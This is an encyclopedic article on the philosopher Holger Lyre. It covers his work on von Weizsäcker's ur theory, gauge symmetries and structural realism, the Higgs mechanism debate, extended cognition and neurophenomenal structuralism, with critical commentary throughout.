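# Holger Lyre: philosopher of physics, mind and artificial intelligence

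## Training, career and early work on information

Holger Lyre, born in 1965, is a German philosopher of science who holds the chair of Theoretical Philosophy at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg. He began with the foundations of quantum theory and information, moved on to gauge theory and structural realism, and later worked on the mind, the brain and artificial intelligence. In his first research position, he worked on an unusual theory of physics in which the smallest constituents of the world are yes-or-no questions and space follows from their mathematics.

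### Career

By August 1994 Lyre was working at the Institute of Philosophy of the Ruhr University Bochum, with graduate funding from the university. There he wrote *The Quantum Theory of Ur-Objects as a Theory of Information* (1995), a paper about the physics of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Von Weizsäcker and his collaborator Thomas Görnitz commented on the manuscript. Lyre thanked Michael Drieschner for his support. Drieschner had written a doctoral thesis with von Weizsäcker on the axioms of quantum mechanics, according to his page *Prof. Dr. Michael Drieschner*, and became professor of philosophy of nature at Bochum.

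Lyre's book *Quantentheorie der Information* ("Quantum Theory of Information") appeared in 1998. In September of that year he began a Feodor Lynen fellowship, which the Humboldt Foundation awards to researchers from Germany for work abroad. His hosts were Nicholas Rescher at the Center for Philosophy of Science in Pittsburgh and Eric Watkins at the University of California, San Diego.

He held the Magdeburg chair by November 2013. He also directs the university's Philosophy–Neurosciences–Cognition programme and belongs to its Center for Behavioral Brain Sciences (CBBS), according to the CBBS member page *Prof. Dr. Holger Lyre*. By June 2024 he had written four books, alone or jointly, edited four more and published about a hundred papers, according to a conference biography from that month, UQAM's *Holger Lyre*.

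The entry for *Lyre, Holger* in VIAF, a shared library file, includes a German work on using wavelets to extract edges from images at several scales. Unlike the other titles listed, it addresses a fairly practical computing problem. Wavelets are short wave-like functions. By comparing an image with stretched and compressed copies of one such function, a programmer can find where brightness changes abruptly, from coarse outlines down to fine detail.

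### From a yes-or-no question to space

Von Weizsäcker (1912–2007) studied physics under Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr, worked on the nuclear reactions inside stars, and held a chair of philosophy at Hamburg from 1957 to 1969. Parrochia (2021), in *On von Weizsäcker's philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, describes him as dissatisfied that Heisenberg took symmetry as the natural starting point of physics. Von Weizsäcker wanted to know where the symmetries come from, and he looked for the answer in the questions that an experimenter puts to nature. Lyre (2013), in *Carl Friedrich von Weizsäckers Philosophie des Geistes*, quotes his account of how the central idea came to him at six one morning in autumn 1954, during a stay at a spa.

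The construction starts from any experiment with a definite set of possible results. Von Weizsäcker called a set of n propositions an n-fold alternative if a test will show exactly one of them to be true. A throw of a die, for example, is a sixfold alternative. Three yes-or-no questions can encode it, because they allow 2³ = 8 combinations of answers, enough for the six faces. In general, k questions suffice if 2ᵏ is at least n.

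Quantum theory has a counterpart to this. It represents the states of an object as vectors in a Hilbert space, a vector space whose coordinates are complex numbers. A Hilbert space of m dimensions fits inside a product of n two-dimensional ones if m is no greater than 2ⁿ. Von Weizsäcker hypothesized that this mathematical decomposition is physically real and that every object consists of two-dimensional parts. He called these parts urs, after the German prefix meaning "original" or "primordial". An ur is the simplest possible quantum object. Its state is a pair of complex numbers (u₁, u₂) with |u₁|² + |u₂|² = 1. In present-day terms it is a qubit, although Lyre reserves the name "ur" for qubits at the bottom of the decomposition.

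The next step concerns symmetry. Many transformations turn one such pair into another while leaving the sum |u₁|² + |u₂|² unchanged. The important ones form the group SU(2), whose members are the two-by-two matrices

(α, −β̄; β, ᾱ), with |α|² + |β|² = 1,

where the semicolon separates the two rows and the bar marks the complex conjugate. Now write α = a + ib and β = c + id, with a, b, c and d real. The condition becomes a² + b² + c² + d² = 1. This is the equation of a sphere in four dimensions, in the same way that x² + y² + z² = 1 is the equation of an ordinary sphere in three. The surface of an ordinary sphere is two-dimensional, and the surface of this one is three-dimensional. Mathematicians call it S³, the three-sphere. Each transformation in SU(2) corresponds to exactly one point on it.

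Von Weizsäcker then identified this three-sphere with the space we live in. Lyre's 1995 paper gives an argument for this. In physics, distance usually measures how strongly objects act on each other. If everything consists of urs, then applying the same SU(2) transformation to every ur in the universe should change nothing, including these interactions. Position space orders the interactions, so it should have the structure that belongs to SU(2). The argument makes the identification plausible but does not prove it, and Lyre calls the final step an assumption.

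If one grants it, space has three dimensions because of the symmetry of the simplest quantum object, and the universe is finite but has no edge. It would also be less surprising that measurements end in reading a position, on a dial or a photographic plate, since every basic alternative is spatial.

Parrochia relies on a weaker link between urs and space. SU(2) matches SO(3), the group of rotations in ordinary three-dimensional space, except that two members of SU(2) correspond to each rotation. This correspondence connects urs with directions in space, whereas Lyre takes SU(2) itself as a model of the whole cosmos, which commits the theory to far more.

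The result reverses the usual picture of atoms by making the cosmos a simpler object than the proton. An ur is small only in the logical sense that nothing could contain less information. It has no location in space, because it is a wave spread over the entire universe. A single ur is enough to give the three-sphere, and the first thing one could settle about a particle is whether it is in the left or the right half of the cosmos. Each further ur permits a finer distinction, so something as tiny and sharply located as a proton needs an enormous number of them.

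### Potential information

Lyre's own thesis in 1995 was that all this amounts to a quantum theory of information. An ur has no mass, charge or position of its own. Its only property is that it carries one bit of potential information, meaning information that can be gained but that nobody has yet.

An electron's spin illustrates this. In a Stern–Gerlach apparatus, the electron passes through an uneven magnetic field and turns either up or down. If its spin points at an angle θ to the field before it enters, quantum theory gives the probability of "up" as cos²(θ/2). At 90 degrees this is one half, so the result supplies exactly one bit, which is potential before the measurement and actual after it. At 60 degrees the odds are three to one for "up", and the result supplies only about 0.8 of a bit on average. At zero degrees the result is certain and supplies no information. Lyre used the same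 apparatus as his example of an ur alternative, because the experimenter settles the question about spin by looking at where the electron goes.

Von Weizsäcker also understood entropy as potential information, because the entropy of a gas measures how much someone who knows only its temperature and pressure would learn by finding out what every molecule is doing. Lyre took the entropy of a physical system to be of the order of the number of urs in it.

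Lyre then estimated the number of protons and neutrons in the universe, following estimates by von Weizsäcker and Görnitz. The radius of the universe is about 10⁴⁰ times the Compton wavelength of a proton, a length that indicates the proton's size. Lyre therefore assigned 10⁴⁰ urs to each proton. Dividing the universe into cells of the proton's size gives 10¹²⁰ cells, which he took as the total number of urs. Dividing this total by the number of urs per proton gives 10⁸⁰, about the number of protons and neutrons that astronomers estimate. Lyre called this the theory's first empirical test and thought the agreement too good to be due to chance.

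The test is weaker than it looks. The total is the cube of the ratio 10⁴⁰ and the content of a proton is the ratio itself, so dividing the first by the second can only give the ratio's square. The test therefore checks whether the number of nucleons is roughly the square of the cosmic radius measured in proton sizes. That coincidence is one of the large-number puzzles that Arthur Eddington and Paul Dirac discussed in the 1930s, and Lyre cites both. Ur theory gives a reason for it, which has some value, but the theory did not predict a previously unknown number. A further problem is that the radius grows as the universe expands but, on the standard view, the number of nucleons does not.

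A calculation by Görnitz about black holes is more interesting because it has a different starting point. When a proton falls into a black hole, the hole's entropy rises, and the rise measures the information lost from view. For a hole with the mass of the universe, the largest case possible, the loss is about 10⁴¹. This is within a factor of ten of the 10⁴⁰ urs in a proton, which is tolerable for estimates this rough. The calculation also let Lyre explain why such figures never appear in ordinary physics. Nearly all of a proton's information goes into localizing it, and physicists take for granted that it is localized when they call it a "particle".

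In the same paper he described energy and matter as condensates of information, and information as *the* fundamental substance. To support this, the theory had to account for real particles, which it did only in part. Physicists define particles by the symmetries of flat spacetime, but the three-sphere is curved. Lutz Castell, another member of von Weizsäcker's group, had added "anti-urs", which enlarge the symmetry group until it contains that of flat spacetime. Particle states then arise from operations that create and remove urs. Even empty space contains a great many urs, and adding one more turns a massless particle without spin into a neutrino, which physicists at the time generally treated as massless. In 1994 the match with the known quarks and leptons had still to be worked out.

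### Where the theory stalled

Looking back almost twenty years later, Lyre still admired the basic idea of ur theory and noted that von Weizsäcker had anticipated a theme of several programmes in quantum gravity, which also build spacetime out of spin-like elements. But the theory was never worked out, because a small group of specialists had tried for decades to explain how urs interact and had not found a convincing approach. Lyre called this a grave problem for a physical theory, and perhaps the end of this one.

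The lack of an account of how urs interact arguably damages the theory more than he said. His 1995 argument for identifying space with the three-sphere assumed that the strength of interactions depends on distance and that transforming all urs in the same way does not change that strength. Without an account of interaction, neither premise can be checked, and the three-dimensionality of space, the theory's most attractive result, rests on simply assuming that space is the three-sphere.

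Time also raises a difficulty. Lyre's paper describes how urs change over time using the group U(1), which consists of changes of phase and is geometrically a circle. If time were modelled on U(1) in the way that space is modelled on SU(2), it would be cyclic, which fits badly with a philosophy that starts from the difference between a settled past and an open future.

Khatam and Shafiee (2015), two chemists at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, challenge that difference in *Objective information in the empiricist view of von Weizsäcker*. They describe von Weizsäcker's view that past events are facts and that probability applies only to future events, then question in what sense the past is factual. Their example is a particle whose spin is measured as "up" along the vertical axis and then measured along a horizontal axis. The first result lies in the past, but after the second measurement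 the particle no longer has a definite vertical spin.

A defender of von Weizsäcker could reply that the fact is that the apparatus registered "up" at a certain time. No later measurement undoes that, even though the particle has lost a property. This seems right, but the facts then concern records made by large, durable instruments, and ur theory was supposed to build such instruments up from urs.

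Khatam and Shafiee also remark that breaking an object's properties down into yes-or-no alternatives presupposes that the object exists. I think this point is independent of any view about time, and it bears directly on Lyre's early thesis. A bit is an answer to a question about something, so if information is the fundamental substance, it is hard to say what the most basic questions are about.

### Later writing on information

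Lyre continued to write about and edit von Weizsäcker's work while his own interests moved elsewhere. His publication list at Otto-von-Guericke-Universität Magdeburg, *Publikationen*, includes a preface to the 2002 edition of von Weizsäcker's *Zum Weltbild der Physik*, first published in 1943, and a 2003 essay on the past and future of the reconstruction of physics. A second edition of *Quantentheorie der Information* followed in 2004. He and Görnitz then edited, revised and enlarged *The Structure of Physics* (2006), the English version of von Weizsäcker's main book on the reconstruction of physics.

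In his retrospective essay, Lyre placed ur theory close to structural realism, the view that science gives knowledge of relations and, on stronger versions, that relations are what fundamentally exists. Urs have no hidden inner nature or individual identity, and all their properties are relational. He was much less patient with von Weizsäcker's writing about the mind. Von Weizsäcker had conjectured that the brain is how the alternatives of consciousness appear in space. Lyre called the conjecture "fantastic", with some awe, but complained that von Weizsäcker used "mind", "soul" and "consciousness" almost interchangeably and never separated what a mental state is about from what it is like to have it. He also wrote that bold speculation is of little use if nobody can see where to begin carrying it out.

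Two further publications on information do not mention urs in their titles. The subtitle of the textbook *Informationstheorie* (2002) describes it as a philosophical and scientific introduction. A 2017 essay, in a volume on whether the world is computable, has a title that translates as "The concept of information: what it achieves and what it does not".

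## Gauge symmetries and structural realism

Around 2000, still at Bochum, Lyre turned from the speculative symmetry of urs to gauge symmetries, which physicists use to describe forces. A gauge symmetry is the freedom to change a theory's mathematical description, separately at each point of space and time, without changing anything measurable. Textbooks often derive electromagnetism from this freedom. Lyre thought the derivation failed, and his reasons shaped his later view of which parts of a physical theory describe something real.

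### The gauge argument

The textbook argument begins with a charged particle on which no force acts. Quantum theory describes it by a wave function ψ, whose values are complex numbers, and the equation for ψ contains its derivative ∂ψ along each direction of space and time. Multiplying ψ everywhere by the same phase factor exp(iqΛ), where q is the particle's charge and Λ is a constant, changes no probabilities, and the equation still holds because the derivative picks up the same factor.

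Now let Λ vary from point to point. By the product rule,

∂(exp(iqΛ)ψ) = exp(iqΛ)(∂ψ + iq(∂Λ)ψ).

The second term breaks the equation's symmetry. Replacing ∂ with D = ∂ + iqA restores it if we stipulate that A changes to A − ∂Λ whenever ψ changes to exp(iqΛ)ψ, because the unwanted terms then cancel. The new quantity A has the mathematical form of the electromagnetic potential. Physicists use the term iqA for a charged particle in an electromagnetic field, so the demand for symmetry seems to have produced a force.

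Lyre (2000), in *A Generalized Equivalence Principle*, called the decisive step "a mere renaming". Suppose there is no field at the start, so that A = 0. After the change of phase, A = −∂Λ. Electric and magnetic fields are differences between derivatives of the potential, such as F₁₂ = ∂₁A₂ − ∂₂A₁, where the numbers label two of the four coordinates. Inserting A = −∂Λ gives −∂₁∂₂Λ + ∂₂∂₁Λ, which is zero because the order of differentiation does not matter. The field is therefore always zero for the A obtained by this argument. Similarly, drawing curved coordinate lines on a flat sheet of paper adds terms to the equation of a straight line, but the paper stays flat.

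The argument does give the form that a coupling would take if there were a field. In *The Principles of Gauging* (2001), Lyre added the empirical premise that he thought was missing. The charge q appears both in the phase of the wave function, where he called it the "inertial charge", and in Maxwell's equations as the source of the field, where he called it the "field charge". Their equality is a fact about nature, like the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which makes wood and iron fall alike. Electrons and muons have equal field charges and respond in the same way to the same electromagnetic field, which they would not do if the ratio of the two charges varied between kinds of particle.

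Lyre also gave this "generalized equivalence principle" a geometric form, on which a suitable gauge transformation can always make the gauge field vanish at a chosen point. This does not work as stated, because gauge transformations leave the electromagnetic field F unchanged. They can make the potential A vanish at a point, but that is mathematically true of any potential. The principle's empirical content is that the charges are equal.

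*Relativity and Equivalence in Hilbert Space* (2020) adopts Lyre's analogy with Einstein but uses the principle as a method. When a change of representation alters the form of a law, the physicist looks for an interaction whose local effect has the same form. This guides the step from a theory without a force to one that includes it, but does not uniquely determine the new force.

### Electrons around a magnetic coil

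In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm described an experiment in which a potential seems to have an effect even where there is no field. This should be impossible if such a potential is always a mere redescription. A beam of electrons splits in two, passes on either side of a long, thin coil, and recombines at a screen, where the two halves produce an interference pattern. A current in the coil creates a magnetic flux Φ inside it. Switching on the current shifts the pattern, even though the magnetic field outside the coil is zero and a shield keeps the electrons from getting inside.

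The size of the shift follows from the potential outside the coil, which can be chosen to run in circles around it with strength Φ/(2πr) at distance r. Summed around a full circle of length 2πr, this potential comes to Φ. An electron's phase changes by e/ħ times the potential summed along its path, where e is the size of its charge and ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. Half the beam travels with the potential and gains eΦ/(2ħ), while the other half travels against it and loses the same amount, so their phases differ by eΦ/ħ. When Φ equals h/(2e), the difference is half a cycle, and the bright and dark fringes change places. At twice that flux, the pattern looks the same as it does with no current.

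Changing the gauge can change the phase along each path but not the phase difference between them, since Λ returns to its starting value after a full circuit. For the same reason, no single gauge transformation can remove the potential all the way around the coil, although one can remove it in any small patch outside. The earlier objection to the gauge argument still holds, because this potential comes from a real magnetic field inside the coil.

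Someone who believes only in field strengths can predict the effect on the electrons from the magnetic field alone, because by Stokes's theorem the potential summed around a loop equals the magnetic flux through it. But the field then has to influence electrons in places where it is zero.

Physicists tend to prefer the potential, which is present where the electrons are. But infinitely many potentials give the same measurable results. For example, a Λ that is zero until noon and varies afterwards produces two potentials that are identical all morning and differ in the afternoon. Both obey the equations, so if the potential were real, the theory could not predict the potential's future from its past.

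The phases around closed loops, which physicists call holonomies, partly avoid both difficulties. They do not depend on the choice of gauge, and the electrons do travel around the coil. But a holonomy is a property of the whole loop and cannot be obtained by adding up facts about its separate points.

In 2001 Lyre accepted matter fields, field strengths and holonomies as real, and rejected potentials. He considered the resulting nonlocality unavoidable on any interpretation, because the Aharonov–Bohm effect depends on the hole that the coil makes in the region where the electrons can travel. *Holism and Structuralism in U(1) Gauge Theory* (Lyre 2004) presented the effect as a case in which the evidence does not settle what exists, and described the nonlocality as a holism of space and time, distinct from that of entangled quantum particles. Lyre still thought that a realist could hardly be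 content with potentials that depend on a choice of gauge.

Afriat (2013), in *Is the world made of loops?*, counts Lyre and the philosopher Richard Healey as defenders of loops and finds loops "just as flimsy as the potentials". Many potentials correspond to one field, and many loops around the coil give one phase, so choosing a particular loop is as arbitrary as choosing a particular potential. Afriat also asks how the impossibility of measuring one thing could make another thing real. These objections are a problem for anyone who takes individual loops to be real. Lyre can respond by treating the measurable phase as real without saying the same of any particular curve, and his case against potentials rests on the failure of prediction as well as on measurement.

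A more serious rival uses fibre bundles, in which each point of spacetime has its own circle of possible phases and a "connection" specifies how to compare the circles at neighbouring points. A phase carried around the coil by this rule comes back rotated. In *The metaphysics of fibre bundles*, Jacobs (2023) argues that this account is local and separable, though it still involves a form of holism. If so, Lyre was too quick to call a nonlocal account unavoidable. Realism about bundles has its own difficulties. *What Price Fiber Bundle Substantivalism?* (2025) examines whether the problem of prediction returns for the bundle itself, and cites a 1999 paper by Lyre as one of the few earlier treatments.

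### What kind of structural realist?

Like the 2004 paper, Lyre's book *Lokale Symmetrien und Wirklichkeit* ("Local Symmetries and Reality"), from the same year, connects gauge theories with structural realism. The connection depends on a difference between two sorts of symmetry. Rotations correspond to physical events, such as the turning of a compass needle, but gauge transformations do not. A realist about gauge theories should therefore believe only in what gauge transformations leave unchanged, such as field strengths, holonomies and charges.

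Structural realists disagree about what this leaves of objects. In *Humean Perspectives on Structural Realism* (2010), Lyre separates three positions:

- Epistemic structural realism holds that there are objects as well as relations, but that science gives access only to the relations.
- Eliminative ontic structural realism holds that there are relations and no objects.
- Non-eliminative ontic structural realism keeps the objects but allows them nothing beyond the relations in which they stand.

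Lyre's "Intermediate Structural Realism", which he had already defended in Lyre (2009), is a milder form of the last. On this view, objects have both relational properties and "structurally derived intrinsic properties", which an object has whether or not anything else exists. His examples are mass, spin and charge, which sort particles into kinds but do not distinguish one electron from another.

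He illustrates this with a universe that contains a single electron. If all properties are relations to other objects, the electron cannot have a charge, because there are no other objects. Lyre thinks that it does have one, because even a single electron is an instance of the symmetry U(1), the group of phase changes behind electromagnetism. This fits how physicists talk about charge, but "derived" is a rather strong word. U(1) allows a particle to have zero charge, and the symmetry alone does not settle which of the permitted charges occur. The electron's particular charge therefore looks like a further fact about it.

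Another difficulty is that a purely structural description cannot distinguish between parts of physics that share the same mathematics. SU(2) appears in the theories of both the strong and the weak force, and U(1) describes change over time as well as electromagnetic phase. This difficulty is related to the Newman problem, the objection that any collection with enough members contains some suitable relations. Lyre answers that experiments put us in contact with the invariant properties themselves, so we can observe whether a current is electric or a flow of water. This answer works for water, but it is harder to see how it works for a quark, whose properties physicists know only through long chains of theory.

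Unlike some structural realists, he also declined to give structures causal powers. On his "Humean" view, a structure is a pattern in the world as a whole, and nothing makes that pattern necessary. He has to give up David Lewis's picture of the world as a mosaic of local facts, since holonomies do not fit into it. Lyre admitted that the account was static and did not yet explain how change arises.

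In *Berry phase and quantum structure* (2014), Lyre extended the argument from forces to quantum theory in general. A Berry phase is a phase that a quantum system picks up when its conditions change slowly and then return to their starting values. This phase too belongs to a closed path, and he concluded that the bundle structure behind it is as real as the structure of spacetime.

### Rival theories with different structures

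Underdetermination arises when rival theories fit all the evidence but disagree about what exists. Structural realists' standard reply is that the rivals differ over objects but agree on structure. Lyre had found a counterexample to this reply before he became a structural realist. *Curve It, Gauge It, or Leave It?* (Lyre and Eynck 2001) compares four empirically equivalent versions of general relativity, including Einstein's own and one built on the symmetry of translations.

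In Einstein's version, gravity is the curvature of spacetime. In a "teleparallel" version, spacetime has torsion but no curvature. Torsion means that small parallelograms fail to close, so a step east and then a step north ends somewhere slightly different from the same steps in the opposite order. Curvature and torsion are both structure, so the two versions still disagree even if we are realists only about structure and not about objects.

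Lyre (2009), in *Is Structural Underdetermination Possible?* (*Synthese*, 2011), accepted that such cases cannot be excluded, but replied that underdetermination is perhaps not such a terrible threat to realism. The reply is reasonable, but if realists can tolerate underdetermination, the open choice between fields, potentials and loops gives them less reason to become structural realists. The argument from invariants remains, because it does not depend on underdetermination.

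The case that Lyre and Eynck studied has since attracted much discussion. *Is spacetime curved?* (2025) builds on their work and treats the teleparallel theory as a challenge to realism about curvature, with a possible exception for effects at the boundaries of spacetime. Mulder (2025), in *Is the geometric trinity of gravity a problematic case of underdetermination?*, adds a theory in which gravity comes from changes in the lengths of arrows as they are moved from place to place. Mulder distinguishes choosing one of the theories, for instance by simplicity, from reinterpreting them through a common core or a larger framework. The common core would suit Lyre best, if it retains enough structure to be worth believing in.

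### Does the Higgs mechanism exist?

Lyre's best-known application of his view of gauge symmetry is to the origin of mass. In the 1960s physicists needed massive particles to carry the weak force, because its range is so short. They also needed gauge symmetry to keep infinities out of their calculations. But gauge symmetry forbids a simple mass term, ½m²A², because the term changes when A becomes A − ∂Λ. The Higgs mechanism reconciled the two requirements.

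Lyre (2008), in *Does the Higgs Mechanism Exist?*, works through a simple model. It contains a potential A and a complex field φ with potential energy

V = μ²|φ|² + l|φ|⁴,

where l is positive and μ² is negative. The energy is then lowest on a circle of values with |φ| = v/√2, where v² = −μ²/l. Write φ as (v + H)exp(iθ/v)/√2, so that H measures the distance from this circle and θ the position around it. The part of the theory that contains derivatives of φ becomes

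½(∂H)² + ½q²(v + H)²(A + ∂θ/(qv))².

If we call the last bracket B, the variable θ disappears, and the term ½q²v²B² describes a particle of mass qv. Physicists say that A has "eaten" θ and gained mass.

Lyre held that this rewriting only regroups the model's independent quantities. There are four before it, two in φ and two in A, and four after it, one in H and three in the massive B. The electroweak theory has twelve both before and after. B does not change under a gauge transformation, so the mass term breaks no gauge symmetry.

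Textbooks compare the Higgs mechanism to a magnet, whose atomic dipoles point in all directions when it is hot and line up as it cools. In the magnet, the broken symmetry consists of real rotations, and the theory's extra particles, called Goldstone bosons, correspond to real waves among the dipoles. In the Higgs case, a choice of gauge makes the Goldstone boson disappear. Lyre also objected that a negative μ² means an imaginary mass, but conceded that this objection took the starting equations too naively. He concluded that the mechanism was useful for discovering the theory, but that physicists could discard it and write down the final equations directly.

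*Gauge Symmetry Breaking in Gauge Theories* (2011) lists Lyre as a critic of the standard account, along with the philosophers John Earman and Richard Healey and the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who called the term "spontaneously broken local gauge symmetry" "something of a misnomer".

Lyre's claim that the Higgs mechanism explains nothing is less convincing. Multiplying out ½q²(v + H)²B² gives a mass term for B and two terms for interactions between B and H. The two numbers q and v fix the coefficients of all three terms. A physicist who just wrote down the final equations would have to explain why these coefficients are related. Lyre discusses a similar relation between the masses of the W and Z particles, and answers that only such relations keep the infinities under control. That may be right, but it explains a pattern in nature by what physicists need for their calculations.

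Wüthrich (2012), in *Eating Goldstone bosons in a phase transition*, raised a different objection. He understands the Higgs mechanism as a physical process by which particles acquire mass, and considers it an empirical question whether this process took place in the early universe. On this account, μ² was effectively positive at very high temperatures, so V was shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at φ = 0. As the universe cooled, μ² became negative and the field rolled down into the circle. Lyre's rewriting starts with μ² already negative, so it only compares descriptions of the universe after this change and could not reveal the process even if it occurred.

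In *The just-so Higgs story*, a reply first posted in 2010 and printed in 2012, Lyre conceded that many physicists mean this change in the potential when they speak of the Higgs mechanism, and that his analysis had focused on the rewriting. He maintained that neither account has much explanatory power so far. The concession is significant because the main conclusion of the 2008 paper, "no real process", now applies only to the rewriting.

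The discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN in July 2012 did not settle which account is right. Lyre had written four years earlier that the evidence for the electroweak theory required physicists to assume that the particle exists, since H appears in the final equations on either account. The discovery supports those equations and counts against the view that the extra field is a mere convenience, but it does not show how the field reached its present value.

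Later work disputes Lyre's central premise, that gauge transformations never correspond to anything physical. In a thesis on symmetry breaking, Borsboom argues that this holds only for local transformations, not for global ones, which change the phase by the same amount everywhere. The classical Higgs mechanism can then count as the breaking of a global symmetry alone. Lyre had called it uncontroversial that a global phase change is unobservable, and in an isolated system it is unobservable. But if the phase of one of two superconductors changes as a whole, the current across a thin barrier between them can change too. It is less clear whether this makes the global symmetry of the entire universe physical, since there is no second system to compare it with.

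## From extended minds to the structure of experience

While still writing about the Higgs mechanism, Lyre began to ask how much of the mind depends on things outside the brain. In a 2008 paper on handedness, he argued that nobody can convey the meaning of "left" and "right" by description alone, and proposed this as a case of thought that depends on having a body. He soon defended the bolder thesis of extended cognition, on which thinking sometimes includes the objects a person uses.

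### Otto's notebook

The standard example comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who introduced the thesis in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and is therefore part of his mind.

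The obvious worry is that if a notebook counts, the whole internet might count too. Clark and Chalmers required an external aid to be accessible, stable and reliable. In *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality*, Lyre (2018) made this requirement comparative, so that the aid should be about as well connected to the person as the parts of the brain that do similar work are to each other. A notebook need not be perfect, because memory also fails. Lyre added that its entries have to fit fairly well with the person's other beliefs. If Inga is Otto's best friend, an entry reading "I am always fighting with Inga" is a poor candidate for one of Otto's beliefs.

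Lyre's argument depends on separating the content of a thought, which is what the thought is about, from its vehicles, which are the states and processes that carry it. Extended cognition is a thesis about vehicles, whereas philosophers usually understand externalism as a thesis about content. In *Active Content Externalism*, Lyre (2015) argued that extended cognition leads to a new form of externalism about content. Content depends on vehicles, and Otto's vehicles include his notebook, so what he believes depends partly on the notebook. A twin whose notebook mistakenly contained the address "51st Street" would have a different belief and miss the appointment.

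Lyre calls the older forms of externalism passive. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H₂O. Putnam held that people there think about XYZ when they use the word "water", although they behave exactly as we do. The difference in chemistry has no effect on what anyone does, whereas changing an entry in Otto's notebook changes where he goes, so Lyre counts the notebook as active. Because the notebook is in Otto's hand, it also gives Lyre an answer to an old puzzle about how the content of a belief can cause behaviour if that content depends on something far away.

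The premise that content depends on vehicles needs careful wording. Lyre writes that content "supervenes" on vehicles, which normally means that content cannot differ unless vehicles do. Putnam's example is supposed to involve the same vehicles with different contents, yet Lyre also holds that one can accept both active externalism and Putnam's externalism. He can consistently hold both if he claims only that some differences in vehicles make a difference to content, and this weaker premise is enough for the Otto case.

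Lyre considers the objection that his view is really "extended internalism", because the belief depends only on what is inside the larger system of Otto plus notebook. He accepts the description but thinks it makes little difference. He cares more that the system has no fixed boundary, since objects join it for one task and drop out for the next.

A more basic objection is that Otto merely consults his notebook, as anyone might consult a map. Lyre points out that people asked whether they know the time often say "yes" before looking at their watches. He takes this as a hint that the knower is the person together with the watch, though he admits it may just be a loose way of speaking. The watch seems a weaker case than the notebook, because Otto once learned the address and wrote it down, whereas the wearer of a watch never had the belief about the present time before looking.

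### Shared plans

Other people can also serve as external memory, as when one partner in a long marriage keeps track of the other's pills. In 2018 Lyre extended the argument to shared intentions. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people share an intention if each intends that they do something together, each intends to do it through plans that fit together, and both know all this. In Lyre's example, Cindy and Bert are publishing a book. She does the layout, he proofreads, and neither knows the details of the other's work. Lyre proposes that Bratman's conditions also specify when one person's thinking extends into another's. If Bert changes his plans and the book takes twelve months instead of ten, Cindy's beliefs and behaviour change too.

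But Cindy would also change her plans if a printer she had never met ran late, and nobody would call the printer part of her mind. The case for extension must therefore depend on how closely the two plans fit together, and Lyre gives no way to measure that. *From Notebooks to Institutions* argues that people who act together follow shared rules, and that a lawyer using a law book helps to uphold norms, whereas Otto using his notebook does not. Lyre has some room for norms because Bratman's account includes commitments to help each other, but Lyre's appeal to "bandwidth and coupling" does not explain them.

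Lyre had already linked extended cognition to language in *Erweiterte Kognition und mentaler Externalismus* (2010). According to social externalism, what a speaker's words mean depends on how the community uses them. A single speaker of English has practically no influence on that usage, but in a gang of youths with its own slang, each member helps to settle what the words mean. Lyre therefore concludes that social externalism is active, but less so in larger communities. The gang example shows that a speaker can affect the community, but it is less clear that it also shows, as the notebook example did, that a change outside the speaker alters what the speaker does.

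### Why experience stays inside

Lyre does not extend consciousness in the same way. PhilPeople lists a 2022 essay of his whose German title translates as "Externalist cognition, internalist consciousness". His theory of experience from the same year gives a reason for treating the two differently. Otto's belief about the museum can differ depending on what is written in his notebook, even if his brain stays the same. But Lyre holds that what an experience is like depends on the structure of neural activity and could not differ unless that structure did. The notebook can therefore affect Otto's experience only through his senses.

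This is in slight tension with his 2018 complaint that brain-bound theories of cognition are guilty of "neuro-chauvinism". If only the relations within a neural map matter, an implant with the same relations should do as well as neurons. Lyre could accept this and still deny that notebooks matter to experience, but then the skull would not be the boundary between what matters to experience and what doesn't.

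### Colour as a space

Lyre calls the theory neurophenomenal structuralism. He first set it out in a 2021 paper with Sascha Fink and Lukas Kob, and developed a more ambitious version in *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre 2022). According to the theory, an experience is defined by its place among all the other experiences that the same sense can produce, and the structure of these experiences has a match in the brain. The theory is meant to explain why orange looks the way it does, but it does not explain why anything is conscious at all.

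To find the structure of colour experience, an experimenter shows people pairs of colours and asks how similar they look. People judge orange to be close to both red and yellow, and purple to be closer to blue than to green. The experimenter then arranges the colours as points, with similar ones near each other. The hues form a circle, in which purple connects violet to red even though the rainbow has no purple band. Saturation and lightness add two more dimensions, and the smallest differences that people can notice serve as a unit of distance.

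On Lyre's view, the particular look of orange consists only in its position in this space. He asks how we could explain why some colours look alike if each colour experience had its own intrinsic quality, unrelated to the rest. An opponent can fairly reply that similarity can follow from intrinsic properties, since a stick of 99 centimetres is more like a stick of one metre than one of two metres because of the length each has on its own. Lyre claims only that the relational view is more plausible overall, not that his argument is decisive.

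A pattern of activity across n neurons can be represented as a point in an n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each neuron's activity. Colour vision starts with three kinds of cone cell in the eye, which respond to different ranges of wavelength. Later cells in the visual pathway compare their signals along three axes: blue–yellow, red–green and black–white. Lyre suggests that the cortex then sorts colours like a self-organizing map, a kind of artificial neural network that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1982. For each input, Kohonen's procedure finds the cell that matches it best and adjusts that cell and its neighbours to match it better. After many inputs, neighbouring cells respond to similar colours.

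A mapping h from neural states to experiences connects the two spaces. It is a homomorphism if, for any neural states a and b,

R(a, b) ⇒ S(h(a), h(b)),

where R is a relation between neural states and S is the corresponding relation between experiences. Lyre also requires every experience to have at least one neural state that maps onto it. Several states may map onto the same experience, because brains differ and change. Two slightly different patterns of activity could both belong to the same shade of orange, for example.

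The formula's arrow points only one way, so the condition would hold trivially if no neural states stood in the relation R. For the brain to mirror experience, every similarity between experiences must also have a neural counterpart. Lyre needs this stronger condition when he argues that the neural structure already contains the whole causal structure of experience, so that experience has no separate causal role.

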